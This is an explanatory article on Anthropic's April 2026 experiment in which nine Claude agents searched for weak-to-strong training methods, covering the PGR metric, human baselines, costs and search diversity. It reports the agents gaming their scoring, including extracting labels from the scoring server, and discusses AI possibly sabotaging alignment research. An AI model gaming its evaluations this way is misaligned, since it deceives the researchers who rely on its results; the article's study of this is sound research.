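# Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: the April 2026 experiment and what followed

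## Training a strong model with a weaker one: the problem and its score

On 14 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days looking for better ways to train a strong AI model using only the judgements of a weaker one. On a scale where 0 is no improvement on the weak model and 1 is as good as training on the correct answers, two of Anthropic's researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports that one of the agents' best methods brought no statistically significant gain when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. The agents also repeatedly gamed their scoring, in one case by running code to see whether it worked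 when the task was to get a model to predict this. Anthropic uses the term automated alignment researcher (AAR) for an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments without step-by-step human direction.

### Overseeing work that people cannot check

Companies steer today's chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works well as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Raters could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. If they rated the model anyway, training would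 reinforce outputs that look right to them, whether or not they are.

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) noted that systems broadly better than people did not yet exist, so any experiment needs a stand-in for them. They followed a proposal by Ajeya Cotra known as sandwiching, in which researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts only mark the results at the end. In a small trial on multiple-choice questions, with an existing answer key in place of the experts, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points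 higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

Sandwiching needs human participants, who are slow and cost money. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger model in place of the superhuman AI. This keeps the core of the problem, a supervisor less capable than the system it supervises. Anyone with two models of different sizes can run the experiment on any task with known answers, without waiting for human participants. That speed later made the problem well suited to AI agents, which can try a method, read the score and try again.

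A base model is a language model trained to predict text from a very large collection, with no further training to make it helpful. Fine-tuning adapts a model to a task by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for a solution to a maths problem, and ground-truth labels are the right answers. Preference data consists of prompts, each with two or more possible responses and a label showing which one people preferred. A model fine-tuned on preference data can act as the automatic judge, or reward model, in RLHF.

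### The 2023 experiment

For each task Burns and colleagues trained three models:

1. The weak teacher is a small model fine-tuned on ground-truth labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples, making mistakes as it goes.
2. The strong student is a large base model fine-tuned on the teacher's labels, mistakes included.
3. The ceiling is another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on ground-truth labels. Its accuracy stands for what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

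Training pushes the large student model to reproduce its smaller teacher's labels, including the mistakes, so the student may not end up any better than the teacher. It could still do better because a large base model has probably already learned most of what it needs for the task. If so, the labels only have to indicate which task the student should perform, and even flawed labels can do that.

The results supported this, but more strongly on some tasks than others. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On 22 sets of language-classification questions, students almost always beat their teachers, and the largest students often closed more than half the distance to the ceiling. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers gained almost nothing, but students closer in size to their teachers could close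 more than 40% of the distance. Results were worst on the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where students typically closed about 10% of the distance and almost never more than 20%. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to how companies align chatbots, and Anthropic's agents would run their search on the same kind of data. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

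Simple changes also helped, though no method worked on every task. The most effective change was a confidence loss, an extra term in the training objective that reinforces the student's confident predictions even where they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Part of the difficulty is that students copy their teachers' errors. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on the true answers often rose early in training and then fell, all within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the ground-truth labels, and Burns and colleagues rightly called it cheating. They acknowledged a milder form of the same problem in their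 own work, since they had scored their methods against ground truth many times during development. As a check, they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

How much a student copies depends on the kind of mistakes its teacher makes. Burns and colleagues built sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. The student averaged out random errors and did far better than its labels, but it gained almost nothing when the errors followed a pattern it could reproduce exactly. In *Accuracy Is Not Value* (November 2026), Li and Cai prove that, for a simplified class of students, the part of a teacher's error that matters is the part that passes through the student's learning process. In one of their examples, two groups of teachers have the same average error, but the student's error is twice as large with one group as with the other.

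Burns and colleagues admitted two weaknesses in the analogy with human supervisors. They call one of them imitation saliency. A superhuman model will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, errors included. Their students had no comparable practice at predicting small models. To test the effect of making imitation easy, they added the teacher's verdict to the text of every question. The average share of the gap recovered dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The test is extreme, since no real model will find the rater's opinion printed in the question, but the loss of nearly all the benefit is hard to dismiss.

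The other weakness is pretraining leakage. The large models had read text written by people who could do these tasks, quite possibly including the answers. Nobody has written down superhuman knowledge for a future model to read, so that knowledge may be harder to draw out. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise newer vision models that had never seen a classification label. The newer models recovered about half the gap. This is mildly reassuring, though people are good at sorting photographs. Both weaknesses are likely to make laboratory results look better than results with people supervising a superhuman system.

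More recent methods have come much closer to the ceiling, but only under certain conditions. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) filters out the teacher's less reliable labels and often matches the results of training on ground-truth labels, but its filter needs some correctly labelled data from a related source. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that students trained on weak preference labels could do well on new examples from the same dataset but poorly on other preference datasets.

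### Performance gap recovered

The "share of the gap" in these results is a score that Burns and colleagues named performance gap recovered (PGR). Anthropic's agents spent their five days trying to raise it. The definition is

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling model gets 80%, a gap of 20 percentage points. A student that gets 64.6% right has gained 4.6 of those points, so its PGR is 4.6 / 20 = 0.23. A student that gets 79.4% right has gained 19.4 points, so its PGR is 19.4 / 20 = 0.97. The accuracies are invented, but the two PGRs match the human and agent results of April 2026, respectively.

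PGR can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In the same example, a student at 58%, worse than its teacher, scores −0.1, and one at 81% scores 1.05. A student can pass the ceiling because the ceiling is only another trained model. Real scores also vary widely between datasets. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), students trained with a confidence loss on labels from GPT-2 had a PGR of 0.61 on one dataset of science questions and −0.11 on one of yes-or-no reading questions.

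The bigger problem is that PGR divides by the gap, so a small gap magnifies measurement error. If the gap is *g* points, an error of *e* points in the student's measured accuracy changes PGR by *e*/*g*. On a test of 1,000 questions, the accuracy of a student that gets about 70% right has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the random selection of questions alone. With a gap of 20 points, that is a tolerable uncertainty of 0.07 in PGR, but with a gap of 2 points it is 0.7, which makes the score close to useless.

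Measurement errors in the two reference models also add noise to PGR. An error of *e* points shifts PGR in the opposite direction, by roughly PGR × *e*/*g* if the error is in the ceiling and roughly (1 − PGR) × *e*/*g* if it is in the weak accuracy. For a method that scores near 1, an error in the ceiling therefore shifts PGR about as much as an equal error in the student's accuracy.

Le and colleagues ran into this problem on one safety dataset, where their weak teacher scored 87.97% and their ceiling model 88.05%, a gap of 0.08 points. An ordinary student scored 88.79%, a gain of 0.82 points over the teacher, which gives a PGR of more than 10, or over 1,000%. Across three repeated runs, the standard deviation of each of these accuracies was between 0.42 and 0.48 points, at least five times the gap, so this PGR carries almost no information about the method. Le and colleagues therefore also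 report the plain gain in percentage points. Anthropic avoided the worst of the problem by choosing two models with a substantial gap between them.

Another limitation of PGR, whatever models are used, is that computing it requires ground-truth labels, both to grade the student and to train the ceiling model. Nobody has those labels in the situation the experiment imitates, where people supervise a system that outperforms them. Researchers can measure PGR on tasks with known answers and hope that a method that does well on them also does well where PGR can't be measured.

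### The plan to have AI do alignment research

Weak-to-strong supervision developed as one part of a larger plan to have AI systems do much of alignment research themselves. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, described this plan in 2022. He argued that people might never solve alignment for arbitrarily capable systems, and might not have to. They could instead aim for a minimal viable product (MVP) for alignment, an AI system capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors.

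Leike had two main reasons for thinking this would work. First, there were more promising projects than people to carry them out, and automation would turn money and computing power into research. Second, he held that judging an idea is usually easier than coming up with one, so people could pick the best from a great many machine-made proposals. He repeated the second argument to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, as a reason for optimism about alignment. He also saw a drawback in how closely the daily work of alignment research resembles that of making AI more capable, since a system that can speed up one can probably speed up the other.

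OpenAI adopted the plan the following year, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team had a deadline of four years and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Its goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on a vast scale to align more capable systems. The 2023 experiment was this team's work. According to an appendix to the paper, weak-to-strong methods would help align the first model able to do alignment research, which would already exceed its human supervisors in important ways.

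The same appendix lists the plan's assumptions, including that base models are not already pursuing hidden aims of their own and that there is enough time between the first useful AI researchers and superintelligence to do the research. Burns and colleagues did not consider these assumptions safe by default and said researchers should test them.

Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another of the 2023 authors, later co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), the technical report on Anthropic's 2026 experiment. In that experiment, AI agents worked on weak-to-strong training, one of the methods meant to make AI agents safe to use for alignment research.

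In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how the plan could fail in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He set the bar for an alignment MVP at safely doing research as good as that of top human experts. He distinguished this from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute anything to the quality or safety of the research, so an MVP could still depend on human checking.

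Carlsmith considers the danger that AI could deliberately sabotage the research or hold back its best work. But he spends much of the essay on a simpler problem, that people may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad even if no AI is working against them. Training could then produce work that appeals to reviewers' biases or games the test, or reviewers might have no idea how to judge the work. AI tools can help them, but perhaps only to a limited extent. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could assess a new result in string theory, even with the job split into small pieces and AIs debating the merits in front of them.

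This challenges Leike's claim that judging is easier than producing. Carlsmith thinks it depends on the kind of research. Some research can be judged by whether a number went up, and he gives better weak-to-strong generalization as an example from alignment. In most experimental science, people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but new data and mathematics keep correcting them, and the record of progress is good. Conceptual research has neither kind of correction, so people can only think about it, as in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future, where experts have often continued to disagree. Some alignment research is conceptual. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part first and using it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

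Much of the later argument about AARs depends on a simpler version of this distinction, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp, or outcome-gradable, task has a clear and reliable measure of success. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for evaluation, and competent judges may disagree about how well someone has done it. Raising PGR on a fixed set of questions is crisp. Fuzzy tasks include deciding which research project is worth a year of work and judging whether an argument that a model is safe has a flaw. Mistakes on fuzzy tasks can also be more serious. As Carlsmith points out, researchers can repeat a failed training run, but they may not get a second try if a flawed argument leads them to release a dangerous system.

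Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it is crisp, and acknowledged that most alignment problems are not. It expected the work to matter beyond crisp tasks through bootstrapping. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train AARs to assess fuzzy work, such as how well a model plans a research project, from human or other weak judgements. This is plausible, but PGR could not confirm it, because there are no ground-truth labels for a good research plan and so no ceiling to measure against. Confidence in the method would have to come from how well it had transferred between crisp tasks.

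## The test data and the human baseline

Wen and colleagues built their version of the problem from two small models that anyone can download. The weak teacher is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about half a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The strong student is Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer base model, also from Alibaba, with about four billion parameters.

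They gave three reasons for the choice. The performance gap between the two models is large, so measurement error has less effect on PGR. The teacher does better than guessing on the test tasks, so its labels contain some information. And a fine-tuning run takes less than two hours, so a researcher or an agent can try several ideas in a day. Qwen3-4B-Base is not a superhuman model. The pair is useful for finding methods quickly, but whether those methods also work on large models has to be tested separately.

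### Three sets of yes-or-no questions

The experiment has three test beds, and in each the models choose between two answers. In chat preference, a model reads a prompt with two responses and picks the one that people preferred. In math verification, it judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct, and in coding verification, it judges whether a program is correct. The student only has to judge answers, not produce them, as a reward model does in RLHF.

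Each test bed has one set of examples for training the teacher, another for training the student, and two held-out test sets. The in-distribution test set comes from the same source as the training data, while the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set comes from a different source or a harder range.

| Test bed | Training and in-distribution test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, collections of human judgements of chatbot responses | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks for reward models |
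| Math verification | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a large set of maths problems | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition |
| Coding verification | Easy to medium problems from TACO, a set of programming problems | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The OOD sets matter most for chat, because a student can learn the habits of one group of raters without learning much about what makes a response good. Le and colleagues used HelpSteer3 as training data and tested a range of methods, including one in which the strong model writes out reasons and the weak model picks the label. This method beat the weak teacher by 9.95 and 6.25 percentage points on two unfamiliar preference datasets but fell 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3 itself. Anthropic's main PGR figures for chat combine both test sets, which can hide this kind of trade-off.

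Wen and colleagues also tried to remove shortcuts, which are patterns that make it possible to guess the answer without judging the content. For coding, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. If half the programs were for easy problems and half for hard ones, and 80% of the easy group but only 20% of the hard group were correct, a student that could only distinguish easy problems from hard ones would be right 80% of the time. With balanced labels, it would be right 50% of the time. The team also collected programs from a variety of language models, so that one model's style would be less of a clue, and made sure that memorised training text was not enough to solve the tasks. These precautions did not fully work on maths and coding, where the agents found ways to score well without using the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge. Wen and colleagues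 therefore ran the search on chat preference and kept the other two test beds for trying out finished methods.

Balanced labels make the task easier than real oversight in one respect, because a supervisor is often looking for something rare. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for drawing out a model's knowledge without labels on the task itself. One dataset contains safe and malicious sequences of computer commands. The unsupervised methods did poorly on it even when half of the training sequences were malicious, and often did worse when few or none were. Canavan and colleagues warn that testing such methods only on standard preference datasets would probably make them look better than they are. They did not test fine-tuning on weak labels, so the warning applies most directly to unsupervised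 elicitation, one of Anthropic's four baselines.

### The methods the researchers tuned

The plainest baseline is the 2023 method of fine-tuning the student on all of the teacher's labels, mistakes included.

A variation uses only the labels the teacher is confident about. For each pair of responses, the teacher gives a probability that one is better, say 0.95 or 0.55. The researcher keeps only the examples where this probability is far from 0.5, assuming the teacher is right more often when it is confident. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) found that the best confidence cut-off differs between datasets, and that a bad choice can discard so much data that performance drops sharply. Finding a good cut-off by trial and error requires ground-truth labels.

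Unsupervised elicitation ignores the teacher and has the student produce its own labels. The method comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which shares its first author with the 2026 experiment. It searches for a set of labels that fit together, using the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where D is the set of examples with their current labels. To compute P(D), the model reads all the examples and labels except one, and estimates the probability of the label that was left out. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all the examples, so it is high when each label is easy to predict from the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labels that rank response A above B and also B above A. The number α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Without I(D), the search could score well by giving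 every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable and useless.

The search typically starts from eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps any change that raises U and, early on, some that lower it, to avoid getting stuck. Meta's Llama 3 base models, fine-tuned on the resulting labels, judged maths solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% when fine-tuned on ground-truth labels. On a set of common misconceptions, accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for ground-truth labels. On chat preferences, the model's own labels led to 68.0% accuracy, better than the 65.5% from labels by paid human raters.

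These results are striking for a method that uses no outside labels, but it can only find a concept already prominent in the model. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing. On the misconceptions, it matched ground-truth labels with a 70-billion-parameter model but fell somewhat short with an 8-billion-parameter one. Anthropic's student is smaller still, with 4 billion parameters.

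The student's size also limited which version of the method the researchers could use. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the experiment's public code, lists a version that gives the model labelled examples in its prompt. The team left this version out of the main experiments because Qwen3-4B-Base is poor at learning from such examples. They instead tuned a version based on zero-shot predictions, the model's answers when its prompt contains no examples. The 2025 paper describes a variant that first labels all the data with zero-shot predictions and divides it into parts. It then relabels each part using a model trained on the labels in the other parts, and repeats the process with the new labels.

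Critic training, the last of the four methods, is meant to improve the teacher's judgement. Reinforcement learning trains the strong model to write critiques of the answers, which the weak teacher then uses to reach a verdict. A judge who would never find a bug alone may recognise it once someone points to the line. According to *Critique-RL* (2025), earlier work on training critics typically assumed a stronger supervisor who could supply examples of good critiques, which weak-to-strong supervision lacks. Wen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed on models this small and might work on more capable ones, so a low score for critic training here is weak evidence against the idea.

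Alongside these four methods, the researchers measured the student's zero-shot performance without any training, with a carefully optimised prompt that Anthropic had already used on its own base models. If a trained student can't beat this prompting baseline, the training has added nothing. But a model can have the knowledge and still score low when prompted. In the 2025 experiments, Llama base models given this kind of prompt scored 60% on the misconceptions, 50% on chat preferences and 48% on maths, close to guessing on all three. The same models did far better after fine-tuning on labels they had produced themselves.

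### A PGR of 0.23

The two researchers who spent seven days tuning these methods also co-wrote the study. Their best result on chat preference was 0.23, and most of the baselines across the three test beds were around 0.2. On one chart, Wen and colleagues label the human result as their implementation of the 2023 method, which suggests that nothing else the two researchers tuned beat plain training on weak labels.

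That is better than the usual result of plain training on OpenAI's preference data in 2023. The models and data were different, but the comparison makes it unlikely that the two researchers just did a poor job.

Anthropic's four baselines do not include generative fine-tuning, the best technique that Burns and colleagues found for preference data. In this method, the student first trains on the text of the prompts and responses, with no information about which response people preferred. This makes the relevant concepts more prominent in the model before it sees any weak labels. Generative fine-tuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. When it was combined with the cheating form of early stopping, PGR reached 30 to 40%. With this method, the human score might well have passed 0.3, still far below 0.97.

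Other people had also tried to improve on plain training by inventing variations, with little success. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI used the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model to teach Llama 3 8B, a pairing much like Anthropic's. The students beat their teacher on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve. The group then tried several ways to increase the gain:

- They relabelled the training data with the trained student, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and did this twice. The results did not consistently improve.
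- They fitted simple classifiers, known as probes, to the strong model's internal activations. They used these to make predictions directly, to replace the weak labels, or to drop the 10% or so of examples where probe and teacher disagreed most. All three uses did worse overall than plain training.
- They changed the training objective in three ways. Only the confidence loss from 2023 showed any promise. It did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

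EleutherAI suggested that plain training might already draw out nearly everything the strong model knew about the tasks they used. That may be true of those tasks, because weak labels had worked fairly well on them from the start. A better method has more to gain on preference data.

### How fair was the comparison?

The technical report describes the result as agents that "outperform human researchers". The comparison was less even than this suggests, partly because the people tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones, combine them and drop whatever failed. A researcher with the same freedom might have done much better than 0.23. EleutherAI's researchers had that freedom and gained almost nothing, which is some evidence against this, but they were working on different tasks and had no reason to concentrate on a single score.

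The agents also started where the people had stopped. They received the code for the baselines, and Anthropic plots their progress from the human score at hour zero, describing their work as "five further days". The 0.97 therefore came from seven days of human work followed by five days of agent work. Working code for four methods saves a lot of setup and debugging, but it hardly accounts for the size of the later gain.

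The nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in a total of 112 hours, about a seventh as much. The costs were much closer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid outside researchers $150 an hour in their August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. At that rate, 112 hours would cost $16,800 before computing, while the agents cost about $18,000 including computing. Someone deciding how to spend a research budget would probably care more about cost than hours, and by that measure the comparison looks reasonable.

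The agents could also request as many scores as they liked, so 0.97 is the highest of many noisy measurements, which tends to overstate the true value. As a rough estimate, if 100 equally good methods had independent errors, each with the standard error of 0.07 from the earlier example of a 20-point gap, the highest score would on average be about 0.18 above the true value. That is worth correcting for, but it is only a quarter of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. The estimate also leaves out deliberate exploitation of the scoring, which is a more serious problem than luck.

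Finally, the people who set the human baseline were also running the study, and a low baseline would make their agents look better. There is no sign that they held back, and they had reason to do well, because some of the team had worked on the 2023 weak-to-strong paper and on unsupervised elicitation and so had helped develop the methods being tuned. A baseline set by an outside group would still have been more convincing, and so would more detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, the conditions they worked under and any differences from the AI's test. Anthropic gives the number of people, the number of days and the methods, but not the hours worked, the computing power used or whether the two researchers had help from AI tools.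 It has published the code and data, so anyone who suspects that 0.23 is too low can try to beat it.

Even after generous allowances for all of this, most of the gap between 0.23 and 0.97 remains. The comparison is good evidence that a team of agents can raise this particular score far beyond what tuning known methods achieves, at a cost similar to the human work. It doesn't show much about how agents compare with researchers who have the same budget and freedom to invent. Anthropic's August study did not settle that either, because its 28 outside researchers could propose methods but could not revise them after seeing results.

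## How the nine Claude agents worked

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a computer, some ready-made code and a vague suggestion about where to start, but did not tell them what steps to follow. They deliberately used a minimal scaffold (the software, tools and instructions that let a model work as an agent), because development runs had suggested that more structure made the agents perform worse.

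### From an idea to a score

Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could write and run code without disturbing the other agents. The sandbox contained the questions, helper functions for training and running the models, and the code for the human-tuned baselines. The ground-truth labels were kept only on a remote server, which computed the scores.

Anthropic suggested that one agent try reweighting the training data, so that some examples count more than others. The agent might suspect, for example, that the teacher's label is more reliable when the untrained student favors the same label. It could first check how often the two models agree, since the idea is useless if they nearly always do. If they disagreed often enough, the agent would write the code, fine-tune the student, and send the student's test answers to the server, which would return a PGR.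 After a disappointing score, it could read the training logs, change how it weighted the examples, and try again as often as it liked.

The agents also learned from each other by posting findings to a shared forum and uploading snapshots of their code to shared storage, so that one agent could pick up another's working method without rebuilding it. Wen and colleagues kept these records outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident. The records include the failures, which researchers usually leave out of their papers. The team hopes to use them as training data for future agents and to save other researchers from repeating the same failed attempts.

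People started the agents and followed their progress through a dashboard. The public code also includes a dashboard, with a leaderboard of methods, but according to SourcePulse there is a simpler option, which is to run the code directly on the user's own machine. In that mode the agent may be able to reach the ground-truth labels, so a high score could mean only that it had found the answers. Keeping the labels on a separate server blocks the easiest way to get them, though the agents still found ways to extract some labels from the scores.

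### 0.97 for $18,000

The nine agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preference after a combined 800 hours of work over five days. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

These figures are consistent. Dividing $18,000 by 800 hours gives $22.50 an hour. Nine agents running nonstop for five days would work 1,080 hours (9 × 5 × 24), so 800 hours means they were active about three-quarters of the time on average, or 89 hours each. Some probably stopped before others, since Wen and colleagues mention that fewer than five agents remained during late stretches of their runs.

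Agent-hours include the time agents often spend waiting for a model to train. If every fine-tuning run took the maximum two hours and each agent did one at a time, 800 agent-hours would allow 400 runs. The actual number could be higher, since runs were shorter than two hours, or lower, since agents also spent time on planning and analysis.

The $18,000 covered model training and tokens, the small pieces of text that Claude reads and writes. It did not cover the many development runs or the salaries of the people who built the test beds and checked the results. A group that already had a good test and working baselines could expect to spend about this much, but starting from nothing would cost a good deal more.

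The best method that any of the nine agents submitted scored 0.97. Five other methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored between 0.62 and 0.93, all far above the human baseline of 0.23, so the result does not depend on one agent's luck.

### Nine directions or none

The starting suggestions mattered. One agent began with reweighting and another with interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model. A third direction was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. Each suggestion named only an area, so the agent had to work out which methods to try.

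To see what the suggestions contributed, Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without them. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. Anthropic says the undirected team still reached almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.69.

The agents beat the researchers by about 0.46 without directions and by 0.74 with them, so roughly three-fifths of their lead came without any human advice about where to look. People also chose the problem, built the data and defined the score, so Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gives them too little credit when he describes setting the directions as "the only meaningful role a human played in this research" in *Import AI 454*. Still, the undirected team shows that agents could get a long way alone in finding methods.

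The comparison has two weaknesses. First, there was only one team in each condition, and agents that share a forum influence one another, so nine agents are closer to one observation than to nine. Another pair of teams might have shown a larger or smaller difference. Second, the directions led the agents to explore different ideas, but also told them which ideas an alignment researcher thought worth exploring. A team whose nine agents all received the same good suggestion would have helped separate the two effects.

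Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity. Without directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. Nine copies of the same model with the same instructions are likely to do this, since they start with the same tendencies. The forum may have added to the convergence, because an agent that reads about a promising result has a good reason to work on something similar.

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a paper about research on walking robots, describes the same tendency in single agents. It discusses Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, a program in which an agent changes some code, trains briefly and keeps the change only if the score improves. Without outside direction, such a loop tends to end up making small refinements to its current best version. The paper attributes this to the score, which shows whether the last change helped but not which direction to try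 next or when to give one up. As a remedy, it proposes a program that stores one researcher's taste, which the agent consults whenever it has to choose a direction. Anthropic's vague suggestions are a much simpler version of this, used once at the start.

It is less clear whether diversity generally improves results. *FML-bench* (2025) compared research agents on machine learning tasks and found that, among agents using the same underlying model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. A later paper with the same main title, *FML-bench* (2026), compared six agents on 18 tasks under more controlled conditions and found no significant association between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance. Fast early progress and a focused search were better predictors of performance. Greedy search, which keeps refining the current best solution, tended to do better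 when improvements were plentiful, and broader search when they were scarce.

That last finding may explain the April result. Earlier attempts to improve on plain training had mostly failed, which suggests that good methods for preference data are scarce and that searching broadly helps. Nine different directions might help little on a problem with many easy improvements. However, both FML-bench papers studied how individual agents search, and a team can search broadly even if each of its members searches narrowly.

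In Anthropic's August study, Chen and colleagues did not find the same benefit from different starting points. Agents that started from different human ideas soon converged and scored no better. Those ideas were complete proposals for a different problem, so the two results could both be right. But the August study had seven teams in each condition, compared with one in April, so the value of different starting points seems less certain than the April result alone would suggest.

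### Measuring the diversity of ideas

To track diversity, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families. Ten have a theme, such as self-training, filtering the data, changing the training objective or combining several models, and the eleventh takes whatever fits nowhere else. At each step they counted how many of the active agents were working in each family, and computed the Shannon entropy of the result:

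H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of active agents in family *i*, and the sum runs over the families in use. Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when every agent is in the same family and rises as the agents spread out more evenly.

With nine agents in one family, that family's share is 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the entropy is 0 bits. With nine agents in nine different families, each share is 1/9, and the entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. That is the most a team of nine can reach, although eleven equally used families would give 3.46. Some cases in between show how the measure behaves:

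| How nine agents divide among families | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All nine in one family | 0 bits |
| Eight in one family, one in another | 0.50 bits |
| Three in each of three families | 1.58 bits |
| Five in one family, the other four each in a different one | 1.88 bits |
| Each in a different family | 3.17 bits |

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts it to an equivalent number of equally popular families, which is easier to picture. The 1.88 bits in the table correspond to 2^1.88, or about 3.7 families. This is lower than the five families the agents are working in because four of them have only one agent each.

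In the undirected team, entropy fell quickly as the agents crowded into a few families, above all self-training, in which a model labels examples itself and then trains on those labels. Wen and colleagues call this loss of variety "entropy collapse". The directed team largely avoided it. This was partly automatic, because agents with nine different suggestions will start in different families. But they also stayed spread out, which is more informative because they could read each other's results and were allowed to change course.

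Entropy is a fairly crude measure of what a team explores. Claude's sorting treats two data-filtering methods as the same kind of idea even if they have little in common. Entropy is also calculated separately for each moment. If all nine agents moved together from one family to the next, it would stay at 0 throughout, even if the team eventually tried all eleven families. The maximum possible entropy also falls as agents finish, to 2.32 bits for a team of five, which is a good reason to leave out the stretches with fewer than five agents, as Wen and colleagues did.

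### Complexity of the methods

During a long search for a higher score, an agent can keep adding components for small gains until its method has twenty parts and nobody knows which ones matter. Such a method is hard to repeat with other models or data. It is also likely to be overfitted, meaning that its parts suit the peculiarities of one dataset and help little elsewhere.

Wen and colleagues checked for this with three measures: the lines of code in each method, the lines in a pseudocode summary of it, and a complexity rating by Claude. Pseudocode describes a program's steps in short, readable form, so its length depends less on programming details. Early in the search, complexity and PGR rose together. Later, PGR kept rising while complexity hardly changed.

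The measures could overstate complexity by counting parts that contribute nothing. Wen and colleagues think this had little effect, because the agents regularly ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see whether the score drops. By the time an agent submitted a method, it had usually removed most of the useless parts.

The flat curve is good evidence that the later gains did not come from adding more parts, but it is weaker evidence against overfitting. An agent can fit a method to a dataset without adding code, by adjusting numerical settings or by repeating the same training run until it gets a lucky score, and the agents did sometimes repeat runs this way. Only tests on other data and other models can show how much of the gain was specific to this problem. The pattern also may not be general, since complexity rose throughout the runs in the August study by Chen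 and colleagues.

### What the team learned while building the agents

Before the main experiment, Wen and colleagues tried several other ways of organising the work. They report four lessons from this period but caution that they did not validate any of them at full scale. They saw the same patterns across many development runs, but they published no scores showing how large the differences were.

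**Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow.** The team tried making every agent go through the same steps: propose ideas, write a plan, write code, run a quick test to see that the code works, run the full training, analyse the results and start again. Wen and colleagues say this hurt performance because different ideas need different treatment. For example, an idea might depend on the student's internal activations differing between good and bad responses. An agent that can choose its own steps can check for this difference in a few minutes and drop the idea if it isn't there, whereas an agent on the fixed workflow finds out only after writing a plan and all the code and completing a full training run.

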